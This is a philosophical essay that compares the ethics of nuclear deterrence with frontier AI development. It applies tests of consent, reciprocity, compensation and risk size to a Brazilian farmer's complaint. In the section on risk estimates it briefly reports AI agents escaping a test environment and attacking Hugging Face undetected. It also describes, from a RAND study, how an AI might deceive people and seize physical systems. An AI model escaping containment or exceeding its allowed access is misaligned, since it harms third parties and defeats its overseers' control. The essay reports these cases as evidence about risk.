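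In "Nuclear Deterrence: Some Moral Perplexities", Kavka looks at a conflict between two principles. *The Moral Status of Nuclear Deterrent Threats* (1985) describes his Threat Principle as the claim that it is wrong to threaten the lives of large numbers of innocent people. A principle of national defence permits a nation to do what it must to defend itself. If a nation can defend itself only by making such a threat, at least one principle must have exceptions. Kavka replaces the Threat Principle with a weaker version that weighs the threatened harm against the expected benefits.

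The principle of national defence surely needs exceptions too. A country may not release a plague in a neutral neighbour's cities, even if nothing else would stop an invasion. If both principles have exceptions for disproportionate harm, they need not conflict, but we can't work out from them how much danger to the farmer is proportionate to a given gain in safety for Americans.

*The Moral Status of Nuclear Deterrent Threats* notes that someone who never counts consequences could face a similar conflict, between a duty to protect fellow citizens and a duty to spare innocent foreigners. Most deontologists think the duty to spare people is stricter. A father may not take a kidney from somebody else's child to save his own, despite his special duties to his own child. Deterrence creates only a risk of killing outsiders, so this example doesn't rule it out, but it suggests that a government's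 special duty to its own people does little to justify endangering others.

### Defences for extreme situations

Christopher Morris gave a contractarian defence of deterrence in the same symposium. Contractarianism, unlike contractualism, derives moral rules from the terms that self-interested people would accept for their mutual benefit. Morris argued that duties of justice hold only between people who can benefit from cooperating. On his view, a massive nuclear attack would end that relationship and return the victims and the attacking nation to what Thomas Hobbes called a state of nature, where no such duties exist. Retaliation would then not be unjust, so intending to retaliate would not be wrong either.

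Many people will reject Morris's starting point, because it seems to imply that we owe nothing to those who can do nothing for us. Even on his terms, it is hard to see why the farmer would lose her claims, since her country will have attacked nobody. Morris might reply that a nuclear war would leave no cooperation for anyone to benefit from, but the nuclear states are exposing her to the risk now, while they still trade with Brazil.

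Walzer thinks that justice still applies in the worst cases but can be overridden. Kavka lists him with Robert Nozick, Thomas Nagel and Richard Brandt among philosophers who forbid certain acts "absolutely" but acknowledge that preventing a catastrophe might require exceptions. Walzer's exception is for a supreme emergency, a danger that is both imminent and of an exceptionally terrible kind. He thought this could excuse the British bombing of German cities while Britain stood alone against the Nazis, but not once it had powerful allies. He extended the idea to deterrence, writing in a passage quoted by Law & Liberty that "Supreme emergency has become a permanent condition."

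A permanent emergency is a strange idea. We let ambulances go through red lights because they do it rarely, and the lights would be useless if every car did the same. The nuclear states may also be prolonging the emergency themselves. McMahan argues in *Nuclear Deterrence and Future Generations* that deterrence requires mutual fear and hatred, partly because people may psychologically need to hate those they threaten to annihilate. If he is right, each superpower's defence created much of the emergency that the other faced.

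McMahan also doubts that Soviet domination would have been much worse than the status quo for everyone. He thinks life in the Soviet bloc was no worse than in many other countries, including some under American domination, and asks whether you would rather have been a dissident in Poland in the 1980s or in Iran under the Shah. The farmer in Brazil lived under a military government from 1964 to 1985. Soviet rule might still have been worse for her, but it is far from obvious that preventing it was worth a risk of starvation.

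An emergency also excuses only what is necessary. In *The Ethics of Choosing Deterrence*, Weiner argues that deterrence is a choice that institutions teach and refine but seldom compare with alternatives. She attributes its apparent success partly to luck. The hydrogen bombs that fell by accident on Goldsboro, North Carolina, in 1961 were likely to explode but did not. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov did not pass on a false warning of five American missiles, and another officer in his place probably would have. These incidents make decades without nuclear war weaker evidence that deterrence was necessary, though they don't prove that another policy would have been safer.

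Weiner thinks that if a democracy continues to gamble in this way, its citizens should give informed consent. They can hardly do so now, because even members of Congress lack full access to nuclear targeting plans. But even if every American gave informed consent, the United States would still not have the farmer's consent.

### Deterrence as a transition

In 1982 Pope John Paul II told the United Nations that deterrence could still be morally acceptable as a step towards progressive disarmament, though not as an end in itself. On this basis, the American Catholic bishops gave deterrence a temporary, "strictly conditioned" acceptance in *The Challenge of Peace*. It had to serve only to prevent others from using nuclear weapons, so they rejected plans to fight and win a nuclear war. They also rejected the pursuit of nuclear superiority, and asked whether each new weapon would make disarmament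 more or less likely.

The bishops also opposed limited nuclear war, including limited retaliation. They therefore accepted a deterrent while condemning almost every way of using it. *The Moral Status of Nuclear Deterrent Threats* considers the letter's treatment of threats and intentions among its least satisfactory parts. The bishops can answer part of this criticism by saying that a person who should not have a bomb may still have to hold on to it while someone defuses it, but that answer works only if someone is defusing it.

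Weiner notes that Pope Francis later went further and called even the possession of nuclear weapons immoral. He may not have needed a new principle for this. If deterrence was acceptable only as a step towards disarmament, it stopped being acceptable when the nuclear states stopped moving towards it. When Francis condemned possession in 2017, he also appealed to the risk of accidental detonation. That reason applies directly to the farmer, because it doesn't depend on anyone's intention to retaliate.

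### Nye's conditions for just deterrence

Nye also accepts deterrence only conditionally, but he is willing to keep it much longer. He takes three conditions from just-war thinking: a just and proportionate cause, limits on means, and prudence about consequences. From these he derives five maxims. States should treat self-defence as a just but limited cause, never treat nuclear weapons as normal weapons, minimise harm to innocent people, reduce the risk of nuclear war in the near term, and try to rely less on nuclear weapons over time.

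He counts defending allies as self-defence, and thinks it also discourages them from building their own bombs. But he would rely on nuclear weapons for this as little as possible. He thinks American protection of Japan is credible because American troops stationed there would share the danger, not because of nuclear weapons in the country.

Nye uses a calculation by the physicist Richard Garwin to explain why he can accept some risk. Suppose the chance of nuclear war is 1 percent this year, and each year governments reduce it to 80 percent of what it was the year before. The total chance for all time is then about

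$$0.01 + 0.01(0.8) + 0.01(0.8)^2 + \dots = \frac{0.01}{1-0.8} = 0.05.$$

Nye thinks that we can live moral lives with a total risk of 5 percent.

The result depends on the improvement never stopping. If it stopped after ten years, the yearly risk would stay at about 0.1 percent, which adds up to about 10 percent over the next century. Garwin's calculation therefore supports deterrence only under a policy that keeps making it safer.

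Joan Rohlfing's *The Myth of “Just” Nuclear Deterrence* (2023) argues that Nye's conditions cannot be met. A nuclear threat is credible only if the state builds the weapons, plans their use and rehearses launching them, which she thinks amounts to treating them as normal weapons. She also argues that governments reject steps that would make deterrence safer, such as making deep cuts to their arsenals, promising not to use nuclear weapons first, or taking missiles off high alert, because they fear weakening the threat.

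Some of this shows only that governments are failing to meet the conditions. Nye points out that the world's stockpile has fallen to about 13,000 warheads, so states can practise deterrence and still reduce their arsenals. Armed forces also rehearse for many events they do not regard as normal.

Rohlfing's objection about self-defence is harder to answer. She asks whether a state can justly defend itself in a way that might destroy countries with no part in the war, or even cause human extinction. Nye's maxim of minimising harm to innocent people does not settle this, because even the least harm that a credible deterrent could threaten might be far too much.

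Rohlfing wants a security system whose failure could not threaten civilisation, enforced by strict controls on nuclear technology. She thinks today's monitoring methods make this possible. But as Nye says, nobody can abolish the knowledge of how to build the weapons, so there might be some risk of catastrophe even in a disarmed world. If no man-made risk of this kind is ever acceptable, then perhaps neither deterrence nor disarmament is acceptable, but the farmer still needs to know which would leave her safer.

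### Lackey's comparison of expected deaths

Lackey's "Missiles and Morals" (1982) compares the likely deaths under nuclear deterrence and unilateral nuclear disarmament. If the United States gave up its nuclear weapons, any nuclear attack on it would be one-sided. Deterrence might make an attack less likely, but a war would then probably be two-sided and kill many more people.

Let $D$ be the number of deaths from a one-sided attack, and suppose that a two-sided war would kill fifteen times as many. If the chance of the attack after disarmament is $u$ and the chance of the war under deterrence is $t$, deterrence saves lives only if

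$$15Dt < Du, \quad \text{or} \quad t < \frac{u}{15}.$$

If a two-sided war would kill fifteen times as many people as a one-sided attack, and disarmament would bring a 15 percent chance of attack, deterrence would have to bring the chance of war below 1 percent. This threshold depends heavily on the ratio of deaths. If a one-sided attack put enough smoke into the stratosphere to starve much of the world, it might kill half as many people as a two-sided war, and deterrence would only have to bring the chance of war below 7.5 percent.

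A nonconsequentialist also cares who would die. Suppose a one-sided attack would kill 30 percent of Americans and 0.5 percent of everyone else, while a two-sided war would kill 80 percent of Americans and 26 percent of everyone else. At 1985 population levels, the war would kill about fifteen times as many people as the attack. Suppose also that deterrence replaces a 15 percent chance of the attack with a 0.5 percent chance of the war.

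| | Disarmament | Deterrence |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths worldwide | 14 million | 7 million |
| Average American's chance of dying | 4.5% | 0.4% |
| Average outsider's chance of dying | 0.075% | 0.13% |

The percentages are invented, but deterrence really could halve the expected deaths and make Americans much safer while nearly doubling the risk to people elsewhere. The farmer would then have an ex ante complaint against it, even though it saved lives overall. An American would have a much larger complaint against disarmament, so a contractualist who compared only the size of their complaints might still prefer deterrence. To side with the farmer, a contractualist would have to give weight to the fact that she is a bystander and that the Americans are protecting themselves by increasing her risk.

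Russell Hardin and Kavka both replied to Lackey in 1983. Hardin's reply was titled "Unilateral Versus Mutual Disarmament", and a comparison between deterrence and unilateral disarmament does leave out mutual disarmament. If both sides disarmed, neither could start a nuclear war without first rebuilding its weapons. But mutual disarmament is hard to achieve because each power would prefer to disarm last.

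*Deterrence and Moral Theory* (Hardin 1986) argues that nuclear weapons make outcomes more important than the moral character of actions, because their use could have the worst outcome imaginable. Hardin may be right that no sensible view can ignore such an outcome. It doesn't follow that only the total number of deaths matters, because a theory can give weight both to outcomes and to who bears the risk.

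Kavka doubted that anyone has reliable probabilities for such a calculation. He also counted Soviet domination as a disaster, which a comparison of deaths leaves out. In reply to an earlier article of Kavka's, Lackey argued that a country without nuclear weapons could still have strong conventional forces, which might make it very hard to dominate.

### Adding extinction to the scales

McMahan's argument for disarmament compares nuclear war with Soviet domination, counting the people who would live after either one. He thinks nuclear war would be much worse. So a policy that makes war less likely is better even if it makes domination more likely, provided that the increase isn't significantly greater than the decrease and no other drawbacks outweigh the benefit. He thinks American nuclear disarmament with a strong conventional defence would meet these conditions. The Soviet Union would no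 longer have American missiles to fear or to destroy in a first strike, and a false alarm in the United States could not start a nuclear war.

McMahan reports that most scientists thought nuclear war was unlikely to cause extinction, and he does not claim otherwise. Even so, the possibility of extinction changes what defenders of deterrence are asking people to risk. Each of us might be willing to die for our country, but McMahan points out that this may be only because we expect others to survive. It doesn't follow that we would all be willing to risk everyone's death.

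One objection is that people who never exist cannot complain about extinction, whereas people born under Soviet domination would suffer from it. McMahan answers with an argument from Derek Parfit. Soviet domination would change who met whom and when they had children, so eventually everyone alive would owe their existence to it. If their lives were worth living, they could not say that domination had made them worse off. The reason to spare future people from domination must therefore be impersonal, meaning that it does not depend on anybody being worse off. McMahan thinks that, from an impersonal point of view, it matters more that people exist at all than that they are spared domination, especially since domination would not last forever.

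He also argues that creating a happy person benefits that person. Most people agree that it would be wrong to create someone whose life would be nothing but misery, and the natural explanation is that this would harm the child. If creating someone with a miserable life can harm them, creating someone with a good life can benefit them, which gives us some reason to create people with good lives.

The natural nonconsequentialist reply appeals to what McMahan calls the Complainant Requirement, which holds that an act cannot be wrong unless there is or will be someone for whom it is bad or worse. McMahan rejects this requirement by comparing two policies. A short-term policy gives present people a small benefit but leaves later generations with much poorer lives, though still worth living. A long-term policy would keep the quality of life high. Because the choice affects who is born, the short-term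 policy makes nobody worse off, but it still seems wrong.

A contractualist might answer that whoever lives in the poorer future can object to a principle that lets earlier people use up what later people need, whether or not these particular people would have existed otherwise. That is a good answer for a policy that impoverishes the future, but not for extinction, which leaves nobody in the future to object. Contractualists then have to rely on the objections of people alive today, who would lose their lives and much of the point of what they do. McMahan notes that many projects, such as building up a culture, depend on later people to continue them.

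Nonconsequentialists can also accept that humanity's survival has value without thinking that every possible person has a claim to be born. McMahan's example of two planets supports this. Failing to settle a second planet might prevent as many good lives as extinction on Earth would, but extinction seems far worse. He attributes the difference to the loss of meaning in existing people's lives and the end of human culture. A deontologist could count both losses when asking whether some greater good justifies endangering the farmer.

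But if preventing extinction could justify anything, it might justify a first strike to stop a rival from building a dangerous arsenal. Hardin recalls that Bertrand Russell once proposed ordering the Soviet Union not to develop nuclear weapons and attacking if it refused. A deontologist can hold that the value of human survival makes it worse to impose a risk of extinction, without holding that it permits a state to kill millions to reduce such a risk.

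### Choosing without reliable odds

Most of these justifications require some idea of how likely the disasters are. In 1980 Kavka proposed a Disaster Avoidance Principle for people who can rank outcomes by severity and likelihood but have no reliable figures for either. Under this principle, as quoted by McMahan, they should choose the option that "minimizes the probability of disaster occurrence". Kavka thought that nuclear war under deterrence was less likely than Soviet domination after disarmament, so the principle favoured deterrence, even though war would be the worse disaster.

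McMahan replies that this comparison leaves out the chance of domination under deterrence and the chance of nuclear war after disarmament. Suppose that only one of the disasters could happen, and that the chances were as follows.

| Policy | Nuclear war | Soviet domination | Either disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | 3% | 1% | 4% |
| Disarmament | 1% | 4% | 5% |

Here Kavka's principle favours deterrence. McMahan's argument could still favour disarmament, because war is so much worse than domination and disarmament makes war two percentage points less likely while making domination three points more likely. If the chance of domination under deterrence were 3 percent instead of 1 percent, the total for deterrence would be 6 percent, and Kavka's principle would favour disarmament. War under deterrence would still be less likely than domination after disarmament, so that ranking alone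 doesn't show which total is smaller.

Robert Goodin, in *Utilitarianism as a Public Philosophy*, thinks we should not rely even on rankings. When the chapter first appeared, in the 1985 *Ethics* symposium, he thought that relying on deterrence meant "playing the odds without knowing the odds". In his view, thirty-five years without nuclear war was too short a record to support an estimate. Theories of how wars start contradict one another, and people overestimate how good their guesses are. He thought nobody could say with confidence whether a new weapon, such as the cruise missile, made all-out nuclear war more or less likely.

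He proposes asking instead what each policy makes impossible, possible or certain. He argues that this approach is right if the stakes are virtually infinite, or if we know much more about what is possible than about what is probable. He thinks both are true of nuclear war. If one of two superpowers gives up its nuclear weapons and keeps only defensive conventional forces, he sees no credible way for an all-out nuclear war to begin, since a conqueror doesn't want to destroy what it hopes to gain. A few bombs might still fall, but he thinks that would be far less bad.

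Lackey objected that this reasoning would oblige us to clear our homes of everything that could kill someone. Goodin replied that we have enough experience of carving knives and frozen legs of lamb to estimate how often people commit murder with them, whereas we have no such experience of nuclear arsenals.

It is more doubtful that disarmament would make all-out nuclear war impossible. The historian Marc Trachtenberg told Goodin that if war had broken out around 1950, the United States would almost certainly have dropped every bomb it had on the Soviet Union. Goodin answered that the Americans planned to do this only if Soviet forces overran Europe, which a country with purely defensive forces could not do. But Hardin notes that President Eisenhower reportedly considered attacking the Soviet Union before it could attack the United States with nuclear weapons. A state might similarly attack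 a disarmed rival for fear that the rival would rearm.

Goodin also assumes that the remaining nuclear power is neither mad nor genocidal, and that we could recognise a mad or genocidal government in time to rearm. These are judgements about how leaders will probably behave. It is hard to see why we should trust these judgements if we cannot trust our judgement that deterrence will probably work.

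His argument for disarming alone also depends on there being only two very large arsenals. With more, he would want every nuclear superpower except one to disarm. If even a small arsenal could cause a nuclear winter, he thinks more countries would have to disarm together. China's growing arsenal makes his original case for American disarmament weaker than it was in 1985, because Russia and China might still fight an all-out war.

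If his assumptions hold, Goodin needs to show only that avoiding nuclear war matters at least as much as all the competing goals together, not that nuclear war is worse than everything else. Disarming fully secures that goal and still lets a state use conventional forces to protect its freedom, whereas keeping nuclear weapons gives up the goal and at best achieves the others.

Faced with the same uncertainty, Kavka would keep nuclear weapons because he thinks a disaster of some kind is less likely with them, while Goodin would give them up because he thinks this is the only way to rule out the worst disaster.

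Nobody has reliable odds for AI extinction risk either. Under Kavka's rule, a frontier developer would compare the chance of any disaster if it builds more capable AI with the chance if it stops. If it thinks stopping would probably let a dangerous rival dominate the world, the rule could require it to continue, even though extinction would be worse than domination. McMahan's objection would apply here too, because the developer would also have to count the chance that it came to dominate the world itself, and the chance that a rival's AI caused extinction after it stopped.

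Goodin would ask which choice makes extinction from AI impossible. His reasoning would therefore favour a halt that binds every developer able to build a system that escapes human control. It would give a single developer a weaker reason to stop alone, because doing so would prevent only its own system from causing extinction.

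## Applying the tests of consent, reciprocity and compensation to AI

A frontier developer needs a stronger justification if its work is more likely to kill everyone. Nobody can measure that chance, so anyone applying the tests of fairness to AI has to work with a wide range of estimates.

### Estimates of the risk in 2026

The broadest assessment of AI risk is the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which grew out of a 2023 summit of governments at Bletchley Park in England. More than 100 experts contributed, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated people to its advisory panel. According to the report, computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantifiable assurances that an AI system will avoid a particular harmful behaviour. Companies also keep much of what they know about their models to themselves, so outsiders have to judge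 the danger without some of the best evidence.

Estimates of extinction risk from AI come from surveys and forecasting contests. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) cite a tournament in which the median AI specialist put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at roughly 3 percent. The superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting events, put it at 0.38 percent. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) report that many experts think the chance is around 10 percent. They work for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants a halt, but they can also point to a 2023 survey of researchers from top AI conferences, in which 38 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome,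 such as extinction, if AI comes to outperform people at every task.

Estimates for lesser disasters are higher and easily confused with estimates of extinction. The 272 experts whom Saeri and colleagues consulted gave a 21.5 percent chance that dangerous AI capabilities would cause a catastrophe within five years, but a loss of 100 billion dollars was enough to count as a catastrophe. In Forecasting Research's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 62 percent chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do 100 billion dollars of damage by 2050. A cyberattack could do that much damage without killing anyone.

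All these figures are uncertain. When the tournament's organisers asked members of the public about extinction, a change of wording moved the median answer from 5 percent to 1 in 15 million. Experts' estimates may be more stable, but experts have no past human extinctions to learn from either.

The best case for a low estimate starts from how hard it is to kill everyone. In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Michael Vermeer and two colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, considered whether AI could cause extinction through nuclear war, engineered diseases or deliberate overheating of the climate. They could not rule it out, but thought it would be immensely difficult. An AI system would have to aim at extinction, control crucial physical systems, deceive people for long enough, and keep running after everyone who maintained it was dead.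 Slow disasters would also give people time to respond.

Scher and colleagues would dispute the first of these conditions. They think extinction could be a side effect of an AI system pursuing some other goal, just as building a dam can kill the ants in a valley without anyone intending them harm. People also have to notice a threat to respond to it in time. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI says it learned of this only days later, when Hugging Face told it. An attack on one company is far from extinction, but it is some evidence against relying on early warning.

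The superforecasters' low figure also dates from 2022. They expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in about 2035, and it reached that standard in 2025. They could still be right about extinction, but they underestimated how fast the technology would improve. A 1 percent chance of extinction is reasonable for working through the tests, since it falls between the superforecasters' estimate and most of the others.

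### What the public has agreed to

Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who wants to jump the gap in a drawbridge that has begun to open. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1 percent chance of killing the family in the back seat. The driver asks the family first. Häggström contrasts this with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who had asked few or none of the world's eight billion people whether he might risk their lives by releasing the company's next model, GPT-5.

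Häggström thinks the medical idea of informed consent is a poor fit for large-scale technology, and he does not conclude that Altman needed everyone's permission. In medicine, informed consent means each patient can refuse. If everyone affected by an engineering project could veto it, nobody could carry out large projects, and the progress that has created so much wealth would stop. But he also quotes Hansson's view that anything weaker than a veto is not informed consent, because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out".

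He still thinks AI companies need the population's collective democratic consent. They would need it even if nobody died, because they plan to transform work and society. In his view, this consent would require elections in which AI risk was a central issue and voters understood it, and in August 2025 he saw no such elections.

The United States has since come a little closer to consent. Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, reports that the Democrats who won back Congress in November 2026 are stressing the need to regulate AI. But the farmer in Brazil had no vote in that election, and no treaty makes up for that. Non-nuclear states could at least sign or refuse the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, note that the first binding treaty on the risks of AI, which the Council of Europe adopted in 2024,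 does not specifically address extinction. So Brazil's government has not accepted the risk of extinction from AI even in the doubtful way it may have accepted the nuclear risk.

In late 2025, tens of thousands of people, including many researchers, signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. As Scher and colleagues quote it, the ban should last until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable. Public support is therefore a separate condition, and a developer that had solved every safety problem would still need it. "Strong public buy-in" does not specify which public must agree, and a bare majority of Americans is about 2 percent of humanity.

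The Future of Life Institute, which organised the statement, polled 2,000 American adults that autumn. Sixty-four percent wanted superhuman AI either never developed or not developed until it was proved safe and controllable, while 5 percent favoured fast, unregulated development. The institute is a campaign group, so its poll calls for some caution, but the Pew Research Center found similar unease in a 2025 survey of 25 countries. About half of adults in both the United States and Brazil were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI. Someone can be concerned about AI and still want it, so these answers do not amount to a refusal, but they make it hard to claim that people who have said nothing must approve.

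In *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Decker believes that everyone now alive would accept some risk of death in exchange for immortality, which he hopes advanced AI could provide. Perhaps many would, if the odds were good enough. But when a patient is awake and able to answer, a surgeon may not operate just because he is sure she would say yes, and no one has offered the farmer this trade.

McCarthy allows people to impose a justified risk without asking if asking would be too hard. A developer might claim this exception on the grounds that it cannot consult the whole world, but a company with hundreds of millions of users could put a question to them within days. Their use of its products does not show that they accept the risk, just as buying petrol does not show that you accept the risk of an explosion at the refinery. According to Bengio and colleagues, probably fewer than 10 percent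 of people across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America use AI at all.

### States that cannot impose the risk in return

Most frontier AI development takes place in the United States and China, which have about a fifth of the world's people. The other four-fifths face the risk without imposing a similar one. In 1985, Lackey counted two-thirds of the world's people outside the nuclear states. AI development therefore fails Fletcher's test at least as clearly as deterrence did. The experts in the study by Saeri and colleagues saw the same imbalance in AI risks generally, judging users and the public to be the most vulnerable, and developers and governments to be the most responsible for dealing with the risks.

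If AI caused human extinction, a developer's own staff would die too, which is a reason to expect some care from them. But the risk is still not reciprocal, because the public is doing nothing to endanger the staff. Villagers can likewise complain about a drunk pilot flying over them, even though he would also die if his plane crashed into their village.

The country a person lives in also matters less than it did for deterrence. A farmer in Iowa imposes no more risk on OpenAI than the farmer in Brazil does, and extinction would kill them both. Most Americans and Chinese also bear this risk without imposing any in return, although the American farmer can vote for people who might regulate AI.

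Lackey also objected that the nuclear states were doing their best to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons. Export controls on AI chips look similar. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022. In January 2025 it announced caps on sales to most other countries, including Brazil, but it dropped the plan that May before the caps took effect. Americans can argue that the controls keep a dangerous technology from spreading, which is the same argument the nuclear states made for their own restrictions.

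The resemblance is only partial, because some developers publish models that anyone can download and modify, whereas nuclear states keep their warhead designs secret. A country without a frontier developer can therefore get much closer to frontier AI than a country without a bomb programme can get to a bomb. But a country without a frontier developer would still struggle to train the most capable models, which takes thousands of expensive chips.

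The treaty that Scher and colleagues propose would restrict other countries much more than export controls do now. The United States and China would initially be the only members of its governing council. Inspectors would monitor any facility with more computing power than 16 H100 AI chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Countries that refused to join might face sanctions. Brazil would have good reason to resent the council. But the treaty would stop American and Chinese companies from training more powerful models, whereas the Non-Proliferation Treaty let five states keep their bombs. Such a treaty would make the farmer safer, even though she would have little say under it.

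She would gain nothing if Brazil made the risk more reciprocal by training its own frontier models. As with nuclear weapons, that would make the overall risk larger.

### Paying for the risk

An AI developer could not compensate anyone after human extinction, because neither the victims nor the company would still exist. The developer could therefore promise any sum without ever having to pay it. After a nuclear war, some of the injured would survive, and so might a government that owed them compensation, even if it could not pay in full.

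Insurance is the usual way to make a promise of payment credible. According to the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), the AI developer Anthropic told investors that a catastrophic AI incident might be too large for the entire insurance industry to underwrite. That warning covers disasters that insurers would survive, so it applies even more strongly to extinction.

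Developers could instead pay people now for bearing the risk, as nuclear states could have done. On McCarthy's way of measuring burdens, a 1 percent chance of death is a hundredth as bad as certain death. American government agencies count the prevention of one death as worth about 13 million dollars, which would make the burden on each person worth 130,000 dollars. For eight billion people, the bill would be

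$$8{,}000{,}000{,}000 \times 130{,}000 \approx 10^{15} \text{ dollars},$$

or roughly nine years of the world's economic output. If a life were worth a tenth as much, the bill would still come to most of a year's output. Whether people will receive something else of value from AI, such as new medicines, is a question about who benefits.

For now, the public pays some of the costs of AI development instead of being compensated. When California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the attack on Hugging Face, the California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) objected to making the public pay to protect itself from the company's experiments. Bengio and colleagues note that many harms from AI fall on outsiders and that it is still unclear who is legally liable for them.

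### How large each person's complaint is

If a catastrophe has probability $p$ and would kill a share $f$ of the people it endangers, the average risk to each of them is $pf$. For nuclear war, $f$ is less than one. Lackey's figure of 200 million deaths was about 4 percent of the population outside the United States, so a 1 percent chance of war gave each of those people an average risk of about 1 in 2,300. Extinction kills everyone, so $f$ is one, and a 1 percent chance of extinction is a 1 in 100 risk to each person. Everyone faces that same risk, whereas in a nuclear winter a farmer with a full granary might be much safer than her neighbours.

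The nuclear figure is a yearly risk, while most estimates for AI cover the rest of the century, so the table converts everything to a yearly risk.

| Source of the risk | Share of those exposed who would die | Yearly risk to each person |
|---|---|---|
| AI extinction, 0.38% spread over 75 years | All | 1 in 20,000 |
| American drivers in 1985 | – | 1 in 11,700 |
| AI extinction, 3% spread over 75 years | All | 1 in 2,500 |
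| Nuclear war at 1% a year, Lackey's death toll | 4% | 1 in 2,300 |
| AI extinction, 10% spread over 75 years | All | 1 in 710 |
| AI extinction, 3% spread over 10 years | All | 1 in 330 |
| Nuclear war at 1% a year, 5 of 8 billion starve | 63% | 1 in 160 |

On the AI specialists' estimate of 3 percent, each person's yearly risk from AI is about what Lackey's outsiders faced, or several times greater if the danger falls mostly in the next ten years. On the superforecasters' estimate, the yearly risk is smaller than the risk from American drivers in 1985. AI therefore gives the farmer a larger complaint than deterrence did only on some estimates.

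These are ex ante complaints, which depend on each person's prospects. A policy can instead be judged ex post, by asking what the people who end up harmed could say and discounting each complaint by the chance that anyone ends up in that position. The two approaches often give different verdicts. *Longtermism and aggregation* (Curran, 2025) describes 100 million people who each have a one-in-a-million chance of dying in an AI disaster. If their risks were independent, about 100 of them would almost certainly die. Each person's ex ante complaint would be tiny, but ex post there would be about 100 complaints of nearly certain death.

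Curran points out that the risks in such a disaster are linked. Either all 100 million people die or none do, so no outcome has 100 deaths. Each person has an ex post complaint about dying, but it has to be discounted by its one-in-a-million probability, which makes it as weak as the ex ante complaint.

Nuclear war falls between independent risks and extinction. Someone who would starve in a war has an ex post complaint of strength $p$, but her ex ante complaint, before anyone knows who would starve, is only $pf$. On Lackey's figures, the ex post complaint is about 23 times as strong. With extinction the two are equal, so neither a developer who wants the complaint to look smaller nor a critic who wants it to look larger gains anything by choosing one measure over the other.

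Curran's own conclusion might seem to count against the farmer. She compares a donation that would save ten patients from certain death with one that would cut the risk of the AI disaster by five in ten million. She thinks the donor must save the patients, because a complaint about a tiny risk cannot compete with one about near-certain death. Similarly, if a child is choking across the road, you must go and help, despite the very small chance that a car will hit you.

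A 1 percent risk is 20,000 times as large as the reduction in Curran's example. Most people would think you could refuse to cross a road if doing so had a 1 in 100 chance of killing you, so by her own test a complaint of that size does seem able to compete. Curran is also discussing claims to be helped, and people generally have a stronger claim not to be endangered than to be rescued.

Neither measure gives a complaint extra weight because eight billion people share it. McCarthy would let their rights combine into a stronger constraint. Francis (2024), in *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*, also rejects the most popular versions of both measures, and argues that we should sometimes act to prevent a small risk of serious harm to many people. If either is right, the figure of 1 in 100 understates how wrong it is to risk extinction.

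### Whether everyday risks excuse it

Decker thinks a deontologist could hardly oppose advanced AI "without hypocrisy", because everyday acts also risk killing people. We might run someone over on the way to work, give a friend the flu by talking to her, or catch a disease outdoors that goes on to wipe out humanity. So in his view, the fact that AI might kill people is not enough reason to oppose it. Once deontologists start to argue about how likely that is, he says, they have accepted consequentialism.

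He is right that the mere existence of a risk proves nothing. Häggström makes the same point about crossing the street, which always has a minute chance of starting a chain of events that ends in global catastrophe. A wrong turn in Sarajevo in 1914 helped to start a world war. Häggström would not object to a new model because of a $10^{-30}$ chance that it would end civilisation.

Someone can care about probabilities without being a consequentialist. If you promise to meet a friend at noon, you can think that arriving five minutes late is forgivable and arriving five hours late is not, without adding up anybody's happiness. Similarly, a deontologist can hold that nobody may expose another person to more than a certain risk without her agreement, even when doing so would produce more good overall, whereas a consequentialist would drop the limit in that case.

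The risks in Decker's examples are also much smaller than the one he is defending. The Sunday driver in McCarthy's example has a one in a million chance of killing Jones, so it would take about 10,000 drives past his house to expose him to a 1 percent risk. We let people with colds go to parties, but we expect someone with Ebola to stay at home. Decker's comparison is stronger if the superforecasters are right, because each person's yearly risk would then be lower than the risk from driving. The farmer would then have to rely on the other tests, which driving comes much closer to passing than AI does.

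The computer scientist Scott Aaronson coined the term "Faust parameter" for the highest chance of extinction that a person would accept in return for continued AI development. His own is 2 percent, because he hopes AI will save us from other dangers. Häggström does not give a figure, but says his limit is far below the current risk, which he puts in double digits. He thinks the burden of proof is on developers to show that the risk is small before they release a model.

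He also warns against applying such a limit to each model separately. If each release had a 2 percent chance of causing extinction, the chance of surviving $n$ releases would be $0.98^n$, which falls below one half at the 35th release. Every developer could still truthfully say that its latest model was within the limit. Even if the 2 percent limit applied to all AI development combined, Aaronson's willingness to take that chance with his own life would not commit the farmer to taking it with hers.

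### Attempts to turn the complaint into law

Druzin and colleagues argue that international law already requires states to regulate AI, even though nobody knows how likely extinction is. They rely on the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay measures against serious and irreversible harm. They regard it as a general principle of international law, and combine it with the human right to life, which obliges states to protect people as well as not to kill them.

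The argument suits the farmer's complaint because a right to life belongs to each person, and a state can fail to protect it before anyone dies. But Druzin and colleagues admit that lawyers still debate the exact scope of the precautionary principle. It is also harder to argue that the United States owes the farmer protection than that Brazil does, since human rights treaties mostly cover people within a state's own territory or control. The nuclear precedent is also discouraging. In 2018 the UN Human Rights Committee declared the threat or use of nuclear weapons incompatible with respect for the right to life, but no nuclear state gave up its weapons as a result.

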